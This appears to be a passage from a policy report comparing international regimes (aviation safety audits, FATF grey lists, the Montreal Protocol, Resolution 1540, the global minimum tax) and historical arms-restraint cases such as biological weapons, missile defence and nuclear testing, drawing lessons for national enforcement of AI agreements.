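Unlike the weapons treaties, civilian agreements on aviation, banking and refrigerants usually don't have to hold between governments that fear one another, and they leave much more to national regulators. Outsiders review how well each regulator does its job, and a country that fails the review can lose business abroad. These agreements are the strongest precedents for national enforcement of AI rules. A Security Council resolution on weapons smuggling and a recent deal on company taxes are weaker ones.

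| Regime | Who sets the rules | Who checks the state | What a failing state can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | A council of 36 governments | International auditors, and regulators in countries its airlines fly to | New routes and partnerships for its airlines |
| Money laundering | About 40 members, by consensus | Officials from other countries | Easy dealings with foreign banks |
| Ozone | All the treaty's parties | A committee of ten parties; scientists who measure the air | Trade in the chemicals, and aid |
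| Resolution 1540 | The Security Council | A committee that reads its reports | Almost nothing |
| Global minimum tax | About 140 governments | Foreign tax authorities | The tax that it left uncollected |

### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for pilots, aircraft, airlines and airports. Its Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of the 193 members object. A standard can therefore apply to countries that never voted for it. A country that can't or won't comply can opt out, but it must tell ICAO how its own rules differ.

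National regulators license airlines and pilots. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, other countries must accept their certificates as long as the issuing country meets the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization. If a country falls below those standards, others have a legal reason to keep its airlines out.

For decades hardly anyone checked whether countries met the standards. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York, and 73 people died. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traces its programme for assessing foreign regulators to that crash. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, its assessors judge a country's oversight, not individual airlines.

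ICAO began its own worldwide audits in 1999. Its auditors recently worked from a list of 790 questions, for example on whether the regulator has enough trained inspectors and follows up the faults they find. A country's score is

satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100.

A country with satisfactory answers to 490 of 700 applicable questions scores 70 percent. The average score among 159 countries rose from 62.47 percent in 2014 to 68.67 percent in 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. It reached 69 percent in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*.

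Countries do better at passing aviation laws than at enforcing them. In 2024 they averaged 78 percent on basic legislation but 57 percent on resolving known safety problems. In West and Central Africa the figures were 83 and 36 percent. Checking only whether members of an AI agreement had passed the right laws would not show whether they enforced them.

ICAO takes the results of repeat audits as evidence that auditing improves oversight. Scores rose by an average of about 21 points in 50 cases and fell by an average of about 15 points in 39. The average net gain was roughly five points, but ICAO had no similar group of unaudited countries to compare this with. The falls also suggest that a good regulator can deteriorate between audits. Fatal accidents have become rarer since the audits began, even though traffic has grown, but ICAO attributes this partly to better technology.

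Other countries impose the penalty. The FAA publishes a list that sorts countries into two categories. A country in Category 1 meets ICAO's standards, and its airlines can fly to the United States and sell seats jointly with American carriers "without limitation", according to the FAA's *Bahrain Achieves its First Safety Assessment Rating* (2024). Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing American routes but cannot add new ones or enter joint ticketing deals with American carriers. In 2019 the FAA downgraded Costa Rica, which had been in Category 1 since 1996, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The FAA had discussed its findings with Costa Rican officials beforehand.

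Thailand's case involved both ICAO and foreign regulators. In early 2015 ICAO's auditors found that the Thai regulator had certified airlines without adequate checks. Japan and South Korea soon refused new flights by Thai carriers, ICAO published a warning in June, and the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 in December. Thailand set up a new regulator, which recertified the country's international airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025. A national authority made all the corrections, and nobody outside Thailand had the power to order them.

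Recovery can be quicker. Nigeria raised its ICAO score from 70.12 percent in 2023 to 91.45 percent in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. Countries too small to employ enough specialists can delegate work to a regional body but remain responsible for the result. Small countries could share AI evaluators in the same way.

ICAO's audits are infrequent, however. Its *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists 20 audits and other checks in 2025, along with seven postponements. At that pace, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach every member once. In 2025 it recorded 2,862 new problems, nearly three times the 985 it confirmed as fixed.

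Aviation rules are also easier to enforce than AI rules. Crashes are widely reported, and airlines gain little from flying unsafe planes. Foreign inspectors can examine an aircraft when it lands in their country, whereas a laboratory can train a dangerous model without sending anything across a border.

### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has less formal authority than ICAO. The G7 governments created it in 1989 without a treaty, and its 40 Recommendations are not legally binding. They include requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Almost every country has promised to follow them, as a FATF member or through one of nine regional bodies. Parliaments write them into law, and national supervisors enforce them against banks.

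Officials from other countries carry out the reviews. As Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) describes, they first grade whether a country has the laws, institutions and powers that each recommendation requires. They then grade 11 practical outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low. The second set of grades addresses the weakness in ICAO's scores, since a country with excellent laws can still fail in practice.

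FATF can put countries with serious deficiencies on one of two lists. A country on the grey list has agreed to fix its problems by set dates and accepts closer monitoring while it does so, according to FATF (2026). The black list is for the worst cases and includes North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take measures against North Korea and Iran that can include cutting ties with their banks.

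A country grey-listed by FATF can lose investment and aid because foreign banks and governments may treat the listing as a sign of risk, according to U4, a Norwegian research centre on corruption. A bank in London, for example, might ask more questions about each payment or stop serving customers from the country. FATF does not ask for sanctions against grey-listed countries, and private firms impose much of the penalty without any government ordering it, so a minister in the listed country has nobody to negotiate an exemption with.

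Many countries leave FATF's grey list within five years, according to U4. *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026), from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, reports that FATF removed Algeria and Namibia in June 2026 and added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that it removed those four countries in October. The countries removed had completed their action plans, which is good evidence that governments changed laws and procedures, but weaker evidence that criminals laundered less money. Statistical studies of blacklists try to separate the effect of listing from reforms that governments would have made anyway.

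Outside pressure does not give countries the capacity to comply. Reviewers gave low ratings to 84 percent of the outcomes they assessed in the world's least developed countries, The Tribune reports. Poor countries were also over-represented on the grey list. More than half of the countries on it in early 2025 were in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025). Listed countries therefore often had little influence over the standards and little money to meet them.

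FATF had begun to correct this a few months earlier, in October 2024, when it announced new criteria (FATF, 2024). Countries that do badly enough in a review get priority for possible listing if they are FATF members, have high incomes or have financial sectors above $10 billion. Elisa de Anda Madrazo, FATF's president at the time, said that members meeting the criteria would "automatically enter the process", AML Intelligence reported. This makes the listing rules fairer, but the members still decide together which countries to list.

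### Ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Its parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every party without further ratification. In practice, they have made these decisions by consensus. To add a new group of chemicals, they need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

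The founders of the Montreal Protocol worried that factories would move to countries that stayed out. They agreed to stop trading the controlled chemicals with non-members and to restrict imports of products containing them. A government outside the treaty would have had trouble buying CFCs for its own industry or selling refrigerators to members. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992. Every UN member has now ratified the protocol, partly because of the trade limits, but also because companies were developing substitutes and the evidence of damage to the ozone layer had become very strong.

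The treaty also helps poorer countries comply. Since 1991 richer members have paid more than $4 billion into a fund that covers the extra cost of replacing the chemicals. A country that misses a target goes before a committee of ten member countries, which usually asks for a plan and recommends help. The members can also suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade the chemicals with them.

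In 1995 Russia warned the other parties that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals and linked aid to its progress. With foreign money, Russia closed its remaining CFC factories by the end of 2000. Downs and colleagues could fairly point to the trade restrictions, and Chayes and Chayes to the money, so the case does not show whether punishment or help mattered more.

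The system later faced a harder test over CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, after 2012. Someone was probably making the gas illegally. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a non-profit group, then visited or contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 admitted using the gas.

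In 2019 scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half, and perhaps more, of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government disputed the scale of the breach, but it inspected foam makers, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

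Detection took five or six years, but China's own authorities made most of the correction within a year or two of discovery, without international inspectors or trade sanctions. That is about as good a result as anyone could expect from national enforcement. The conditions were favourable, though. Gas from a secret factory drifts across borders to instruments that the Chinese government does not control. The offenders were mostly small companies using a cheap, outdated chemical, so the government had no national champion to protect.

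### Security Council Resolution 1540

In early 2004 the world learned that the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of private suppliers. Treaties that bound governments had not stopped him. That April, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 ordered every state to outlaw the transfer of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to private groups, secure related materials and control exports. Some governments objected that the Council's 15 members were acting as a world legislature. The resolution did bind countries that had no vote on it, which made the rule-setting close to supranational, but it left enforcement entirely to national governments.

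States report their laws to a committee of the Council, which has a small group of experts. About 185 of the 193 UN members have filed at least one report. The committee counted about 140 states that had passed laws against proliferation by 2011, up from 65 in 2006, but a state can be included in this count even if its laws have large gaps. In its reviews, the committee has found weaker controls on biological materials than on nuclear ones, and the OPCW's count of incomplete chemical laws suggests a similar problem.

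The committee visits a country only by invitation and does not publish a ranking. The Council has not punished any state solely for failing to pass the required laws. Banks have no reason to treat a country differently for having incomplete rules on biological materials, so the resolution lacks the automatic pressure of a grey list. The resolution is legally much stronger than FATF's Recommendations, but a finance minister probably has more reason to worry about FATF.

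### The global minimum tax

In October 2021 more than 130 governments agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in each country where they operate. If one country taxes those profits at less than 15 percent, other countries can collect the difference, so the rule doesn't need an inspectorate.

Suppose a German group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent. It owes another €10 million to reach the 15 percent minimum, before a deduction for wages and buildings. The low-tax country can collect that money itself. If it doesn't, Germany can. If Germany had no law for collecting it either, other countries where the group operates could divide the €10 million between them.

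A country that refuses to take part therefore cannot attract companies by offering a lower tax rate, and it gives up revenue. The design removes the gain from breaking the rule, so nobody has to threaten a penalty. Governments don't need to trust one another much for this to work, but they do need reliable company accounts.

The United States was the exception. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump declared that the agreement had no force there. Republicans in Congress then proposed higher taxes on investors and companies from countries that used the fallback rule against American firms. In June the other G7 governments agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the two rules that let foreign countries tax profits earned elsewhere, and the Republicans dropped their proposal. The wider group of governments adopted the arrangement in January 2026.

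American companies still have to pay the 15 percent minimum tax in countries that collect it on profits earned within their borders. The US government argued that it already applied its own minimum tax to their foreign profits. That is partly fair, but the American tax pools profits from many countries, so high taxes in one can offset very low taxes in another.

Dozens of countries still apply the tax, so a former official of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that hosted the negotiations, went too far in writing in IPS Journal that the effort "unravelled" when Trump withdrew. But the United States, home to many of the largest multinationals, got an exemption by threatening to restrict other countries' access to its market, which reverses how the penalty was supposed to work.

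### When the failing state is the largest market

Apart from the tax, which needs little central review, these regimes keep a fairly small international staff to set standards and review countries, and leave action against companies to national authorities. Governments accept this more readily than a global regulator, and a country that needs foreign routes or banks has good reason to pass the review. The arrangement weakens as the country under review gets richer and less dependent on others.

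In its latest review of the United States, published on 1 December 2026, FATF, for example, rated the country high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes and compliant or largely compliant with 30 of the 40 recommendations (ABC Color, *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos*, 2026). It described the system as "mature and highly capable" (Jarvis, *US Should Close Gaps In Anti-Illicit Finance Work, Group Says*, 2026). American authorities can enforce the rules when they choose. TD Bank paid about $3.1 billion in penalties after failing to report suspicious payments in time.

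But the reviewers gave the United States low ratings for supervising professions such as lawyers and estate agents, and for knowing who really owns companies. Its rating on ownership was the same in 2016 (Pycraft, 2026, *FATF US evaluation 2026*). This gap is serious because criminals can hide money behind a company whose owner nobody has recorded.

Congress had tried to close this gap with a law that took effect in January 2021, after it overrode Trump's veto. The law required companies to report their owners to the Treasury, and the reporting began in 2024. The Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The original rule would have covered 32 million companies. Pycraft cites FATF's estimate that the remaining rule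 covers 11,667 foreign companies a year. The statute remains, but the executive branch has removed most of its effect by changing the rules that implement it.

FATF put the United States in enhanced follow-up, which means more frequent reporting and a three-year plan to correct the main faults. The reviewers were not especially lenient compared with their treatment of Canada, which got the lighter form of follow-up. Canada did well on fewer of the practical outcomes, with six rated substantial, but it had no low ratings and fewer technical gaps. The United States also avoided grey listing, but this doesn't prove favouritism, because countries normally have to fail on many more points to be listed. Still, the United States would lose almost nothing by ignoring the plan, because banks elsewhere can drop their clients in Namibia but few large banks can do without dollars.

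Smaller markets have more influence when they act together and the company needs them. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA had certified the plane, letting Boeing employees do part of the certification work. China grounded it the day after the second crash, and European and many other regulators followed before the FAA did so on 13 March. Europe's regulator did its own review before letting the plane return. The regulators didn't need a vote at the International Civil Aviation Organization because each could close its own airspace, and Boeing could not prosper on American sales alone.

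Some proposals would certify countries for AI much as the FAA rates foreign aviation regulators. This could put heavy pressure on countries that need American or Chinese models and advanced chips. Other governments could try to put similar pressure on the United States by barring models that no competent regulator had checked. A ban would hurt a laboratory with many foreign customers, but it would also deprive businesses abroad of tools they rely on, and the US government could threaten retaliation as it did over the global minimum tax. A ban would do little to restrain a laboratory that trained a model for its own research or for its government, because the laboratory would have no foreign sales of that model to lose.

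## Whether major powers give up technologies they want

Foreign regulators and customers can do little to a government that wants a more capable model for its own use. An agreement with such a government depends on its willingness to hold back, and many sceptics doubt that great powers ever hold back from a technology they want. The Cosmos Institute quotes and disputes an extreme version of this view, in which humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses. A milder version is that a state that gives up a powerful technology leaves the advantage to its rivals, so it will either refuse a ban or cheat. If that is true, it hardly matters who would enforce an AI agreement, because the major powers would never accept one worth enforcing.

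### What counts as holding back

A case tests this claim only if a state could have built or used the technology, had a strong reason to, and still held back for years. Many famous examples don't meet these conditions. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, includes the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Nobody built it, but smaller bombs could already destroy any city, so the United States gave up very little.

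States can give up a technology because a treaty requires it, because they choose restraint without one, or because they lose interest when it disappoints or something better comes along. Loss of interest looks the same from outside, but it is not evidence of whether a government would keep a promise to give up something it still wanted. The best signs that a state still wanted a technology are the money it had spent on it, its armed forces' objections to giving it up, and what it did once it was free to go ahead.

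| Case | How much major powers wanted it | Agreed or unilateral | Who checked | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American biological weapons | Fairly strongly | Unilateral in 1969, then a treaty | Nobody from outside | Since 1969, though the Soviet Union cheated |
| Missile defence | Strongly, except in the late 1970s | Treaty between two states | Each side's satellites | 1972 to 2002 |
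| Nuclear test explosions | Strongly | Unilateral pauses, then a treaty that is not in force | A global sensor network and national intelligence | Since 1990 (Russia), 1992 (United States) and 1996 (China) |
| Medium-range missiles on land | Strongly | Treaty between two states | Each other's inspectors until 2001, then satellites | 1987 to 2019, with Russian tests from 2008 |
| Blinding lasers | Moderately | Treaty | Nobody | Since 1995 |
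| Weather as a weapon | Slightly | Unilateral in 1972, then a treaty | Nobody | Since 1972 |
| Landmines and cluster munitions | Strongly | Treaties without the United States, Russia or China | Members' reports and campaign groups | Major powers never joined, and some members left from 2025 |
| Heritable genome editing | Slightly, as far as anyone knows | National laws | National regulators | One known breach, in 2018 |

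### Weapons that governments had already built

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. It had run a weapons programme since 1943. In trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, which used monkeys on boats as targets, the armed forces had found that one aircraft could spread infection over a very large area. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some ability to make the weapons.

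Nixon's advisers argued that the United States didn't need biological weapons to deter anyone, since it had nuclear weapons. They also saw that biological weapons were cheap, so American research might mainly show poorer countries how to build them. Nixon was also under pressure over tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and wanted a popular gesture. By 1973 the army had destroyed its stocks of biological weapons. The United States therefore gave up a weapon that worked, but one it could replace. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, but it expanded its secret biological weapons programme in the same years.

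Even the United States did not comply fully. In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the president's order. A government that sincerely wants to give up a technology can still fail to control its own agencies.

Missile defence took longer to settle. In the 1960s both superpowers were building interceptors to shoot down nuclear warheads. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that each side would respond to the other's defences by building more warheads, leaving both poorer and no safer. He put this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967. Kosygin angrily rejected the argument because he thought it was absurd to restrict a defensive weapon. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two small defended areas. They reduced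 the limit to one in 1974.

Historians can't be sure why Moscow changed its mind. Soviet officials may have come to accept McNamara's reasoning, or feared that the Americans would build the better system. Some of the restraint that followed also came from loss of interest. The United States closed its one permitted site in 1976, months after opening it, because it was expensive and could not stop a large attack.

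From 1983, however, Ronald Reagan wanted a much bigger missile defence, partly in space, and his government spent billions of dollars on research. In 1985 his officials announced a new reading of the ABM Treaty that would have allowed more tests. Congress objected and refused to pay for tests that broke the traditional reading. For the rest of the decade, Congress held the president to an agreement with Moscow, with no international body involved. George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in June 2002, and the first new interceptors were in their silos in Alaska two years later.

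The missiles that the INF Treaty banned were also valuable to their owners. In 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides give up all of them. Many people thought the offer was designed to fail, since the Soviet Union had already deployed hundreds of modern ones and the United States had not yet deployed any. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted in 1987, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles while the United States destroyed 846. General Bernard Rogers, who had just retired as NATO's military commander, publicly opposed the deal.

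Both countries could still reach most of the same targets from ships and aircraft, so they lost less than those numbers suggest. But they clearly still wanted the missiles. According to American intelligence, Russia tested one while the treaty was in force, and the United States tested one 16 days after leaving it. In 2024 the United States sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, and that November Russia fired a new medium-range missile at Ukraine.

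### Nuclear tests

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990. In 1992 the US Congress attached a nine-month pause in testing to a spending bill, although President George H. W. Bush's administration and the weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing. The law also barred any test after September 1996 unless another country tested first. Britain, which used the American site in Nevada, had to stop as well. China and France completed more tests and then stopped in 1996, when the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty opened for signature.

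The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect, because 44 named countries must ratify it and nine have not. The nine include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Even so, fewer than 12 of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place in the past three decades, all of them by India, Pakistan and North Korea.

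The United States stopped nuclear testing partly out of self-interest. It had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China about 45, so a halt preserved the American lead in knowledge. Stephen Losey's *Experts* (2025), in Defense News, reports that specialists agree other countries would follow a new American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. A halt to AI development would similarly appeal to the leading country and annoy the others, because it would preserve the leader's advantage.

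The United States also found a partial substitute for testing. Its laboratories now check old warheads with supercomputers, large lasers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, which costs billions of dollars a year. They developed most of these facilities and methods after Congress stopped the tests. In 1992, few people at the laboratories thought testing would be easy to replace, although a sceptic in 2026 could say that it was.

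The pause has been under strain since October 2025, when Donald Trump ordered his "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant, since it is the Department of Energy that tests nuclear weapons, and it already does so all the time in ways that need not involve an explosion (Lewis and Stein, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, 2025). Trump also accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. In September 2026 the Russian Foreign Ministry said that Russia still observed its moratorium but would respond if the United States tested, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026).

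A year after the order, the United States had apparently still not exploded a nuclear device. In November 2026 Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, was urging it to start, according to Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026). He argued that nobody knows how modern electronics would survive a nuclear blast, because existing models describe transistors thousands of times larger than those in a phone. He sells weapons that such tests could help improve, but his point that simulations have not replaced all testing is reasonable. If testing had become useless, the decision not to test would be much weaker evidence that major powers give up technologies they want.

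### Weapons of doubtful value

Governments banned blinding lasers in October 1995, before any army had used one in battle. The ban has required little sacrifice, even though the United States had at least ten laser systems in development at the time and a Chinese company was advertising one at arms fairs that could injure eyes some three kilometres away. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, notes that armies seem to have developed most of these systems to disable optical equipment, which the ban allows. The ban also allows lasers that dazzle a soldier for a few moments, and an army loses little by dazzling people instead of blinding them.

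Weather modification was an even weaker weapon. Between 1967 and 1972 the United States flew more than 2,600 cloud-seeding missions over South-East Asia, hoping that extra rain would wash out North Vietnam's supply routes. The effect was hard to measure and probably small. A convention opened for signature in 1977 bans hostile changes to the environment if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Maas lists weather modification as a case in which treaties ended a weapons programme, but the flights had stopped five years earlier, after journalists exposed them. The convention may still have discouraged later programmes.

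### Landmines and the countries that left

More than 120 countries signed a ban on anti-personnel landmines in 1997, and a ban on cluster munitions followed in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. All three had large stocks, and their armed forces expected to need them.

The landmine ban affected the United States even though the country never joined. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and it spent years paying to clear other countries' minefields. But it never gave up the option. It began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in late 2024.

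Russia's invasion of Ukraine then changed the minds of several members. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus. Their governments had decided that they wanted the weapons, and they followed the rules for leaving, which require six months' notice, so national enforcement had not failed. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in, which suggests that the threat alone does not make a country leave.

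### Genome editing

The only civilian technology in the table is changing an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants inherit. Dozens of countries forbid it, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred the federal drug regulator from considering applications for it. No worldwide treaty bans it, and no international body inspects fertility clinics.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made such work a specific crime. But the authorities learned of the breach only after the babies had been born, when journalists and He himself made it public. The case is a weak test of whether major powers give up technologies they want, because while some scientists and parents want heritable gene editing, there is no sign that a government has badly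 wanted it for itself.

### Four attempts to explain restraint

Scholars have looked for a pattern in cases like these, and much of their disagreement comes from choosing cases by different rules.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) study attempts at arms control from antiquity to the present. They count an attempt as successful if it changed what states developed, built, deployed or used, even temporarily. They argue that states weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", meaning the suffering it causes or the danger that it will upset the political order or start an arms race. Military value matters most. But even a ban that everyone wants can fail if its limits are vague, if armies cannot fight while obeying it, if nobody can tell who is cheating, or if too many countries have to agree.

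Simple bans did better than complicated rules in the cases studied. Before both world wars, governments tried to limit how militaries could use submarines and bombers, but the limits collapsed once commanders found them impractical. Total bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers mostly held. But complicated rules have worked between two countries in peacetime, as with the INF Treaty.

Scharre and Lamberth overstate the superpowers' restraint when they say that the two countries held back from anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without any formal agreement. The Soviet Union tested an anti-satellite weapon repeatedly from the late 1960s, and the United States produced neutron warheads in the 1980s, although it never stationed them in Europe. At most, the two countries limited how many they built and where they put them.

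Watts looks at weapons that states tried to regulate through the law of war, from poison and the crossbow to nuclear bombs. He identifies six traits that affect the outcome: how effective a weapon is, whether it is new, how widely armies have deployed it, whether field hospitals can treat its wounds, whether it threatens the existing order, and how notorious it is. He finds that states have rarely given up a truly effective weapon for humanitarian reasons. Leading powers often try to ban weapons that could overturn their advantage, and nearly always fail. In a 2016 article, *Autonomous weapons*, he applied the same traits to weapons that choose their own targets and thought a specific ban unlikely in the near future.

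He acknowledges that politics, culture, religion and even personalities may matter more than anything about the weapon, and that states sometimes resist a ban on a weapon while accepting rules on its use. The Yale Law Journal's *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* similarly uses a 1996 protocol on landmines to argue that the United States, China and Russia are more likely to comply with regulation than with a ban. Major powers may therefore be least willing to sign the rules that hold best in wartime.

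Maas counts a much wider range of cases, including technologies that states or companies delayed, abandoned or never built. He has described a working list of about 160 candidates, many of which need more study. The motives range from treaty commitments and fear of accidents to cost and quarrels between ministries. He argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that states built better than the plans that states dropped.

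That is probably true, but a long list can't show how often restraint happens, because nobody has a matching list of technologies that states wanted and built. Many of the entries don't concern great powers. Maas notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The states that stopped were mainly middle-sized ones such as Sweden, South Korea and Brazil, and some relied on American protection when they did. None of the five recognised nuclear powers has given up its weapons. Maas doubts that AI will be an easy case, since it earns money at every stage of development and no single institution controls it.

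AI Impacts, a research group, has the strictest rule of the four for what counts as a case. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. It has published three case studies, and its page *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what was at stake. Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Countries that rejected nuclear power gave up $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines might have saved 100,000 to 1 million lives.

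AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by Rick Korzekwa, attributes much of the restraint in all three cases to social norms, backed by national regulators in two of them. Regulators are blamed if they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well, so they tend to refuse. This is encouraging for national enforcement, because domestic authorities held back very valuable technologies without an international agency.

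Korzekwa mainly doubts that anyone was really tempted by the technologies they gave up. Society would have gained from faster vaccines, but Pfizer would not necessarily have earned more. An AI company can sell what it builds, so the temptation is much more direct. Norms also differ between countries, as France and Italy show with nuclear power. A rule that worked in nine countries out of ten would be a great success for reactor safety, but possibly a failure for AI, because a single dangerous system might threaten every country.

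### Which reading fits better

Sceptics can explain most of the cases in the table. Nuclear weapons made biological weapons unnecessary for the United States, weather modification barely worked, and armies could dazzle soldiers instead of blinding them. When a weapon was useful and hard to replace, as landmines were along a border with Russia, states either stayed out of the ban or left it when they felt threatened.

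One reply to the sceptics is that they judge usefulness with hindsight. Watts, for example, says that chemical and biological weapons never seemed to offer much military advantage, yet the superpowers spent decades and large sums on them. If sceptics count every weapon that a state gives up as useless, no case could disprove their theory. Downs and colleagues have the same problem when they explain the deep arms cuts at the end of the Cold War. Another reading is that agreement changes what a weapon is worth. An interceptor is less valuable if the other side has stopped building missiles, and a laboratory that can no longer test weapons has a reason to develop simulations.

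Three of the cases help decide between these readings, because there is evidence from the time that a government wanted the technology. The weapons laboratories asked to continue testing. Reagan's officials tried to stretch the ABM Treaty to allow a project they cared about, and the United States built interceptors soon after leaving the treaty. Missiles of the kind banned by the INF Treaty came back almost as soon as that treaty ended. In each case, at least one great power held back for 20 years or more, so great powers do sometimes give up technologies they want.

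The sceptics are still right about the narrower claim that none of these governments gave up a weapon it thought decisive and irreplaceable. Both superpowers kept their nuclear missiles when they limited interceptors in 1972, and Congress ended nuclear tests without giving up any warheads. Restraint also ended when a government's view of its rivals changed. Bush was worried about missiles from countries such as North Korea, which had not signed the ABM Treaty, and American officials complained that the INF Treaty left China free to build missiles that the United States could not.

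If Washington or Beijing comes to believe that the most capable AI will determine who dominates the century, a general halt would require a greater sacrifice than any case in the table. Scharre and Lamberth compare "no AI" to a nineteenth-century promise of "no industrialization", which nobody could have kept, although governments did restrict some products of industry. Limits on particular uses of AI, such as the understanding between the United States and China that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, would require less.

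They also suggest writing early bans around what a weapon is for, since technical details change. Governments defined blinding lasers by their purpose and did not have to revise the ban as lasers improved. A compute threshold is a technical detail that could become outdated, but it is easier to check than purpose, so an AI agreement might need both.

### Whether an agency made a difference

No international agency brought about the restraint in any of these cases. Governments held back for their own reasons, and sometimes, as with nuclear tests and Reagan's missile defence, a national legislature forced the decision on them. Scharre and Lamberth find that even the legal form of an agreement has had little or no effect on whether it held. Agreements depended on fear that the other side would respond in kind and on some way of seeing what it was doing. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020),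 which proposes ways for AI developers to prove their claims, likewise says that states generally enforce arms control through reciprocity.

Lena Trabucco, a military scholar at the University of Copenhagen, considers institutions more important. She contrasts the weakly enforced rules on expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body, with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose institutions strengthened the taboo. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also finds that the strongest verification systems for three types of nuclear agreement have had no known major failures, unlike their weaker predecessors. That is good evidence for careful checking, but rivals can do the checking themselves, as they did under the INF Treaty. Governments may also build strong verification mainly where they already intend to comply.

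The nuclear test ban comes closest to showing what an agency can add to existing restraint. Its organisation in Vienna runs some 300 stations that monitor for explosions underground, in the sea and in the air, and they picked up all six North Korean tests. This gives every member, including the many countries without such sensors, evidence that a large secret test would probably be detected. The network did not cause the Soviet and American pauses in testing, which began before it existed.

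Very small nuclear tests are harder to detect. A state can set off a device inside a large underground cavity, which muffles the shaking, and American officials suspect China of doing so. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of American warheads. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the suspicions about China. The Vienna organisation could send inspectors to look for traces of a test, but only once the treaty is in force, and the United States and China are both among the countries that still need to ratify it. Until then, if Washington accuses Beijing of a test and Beijing denies it, the organisation cannot send inspectors to check.

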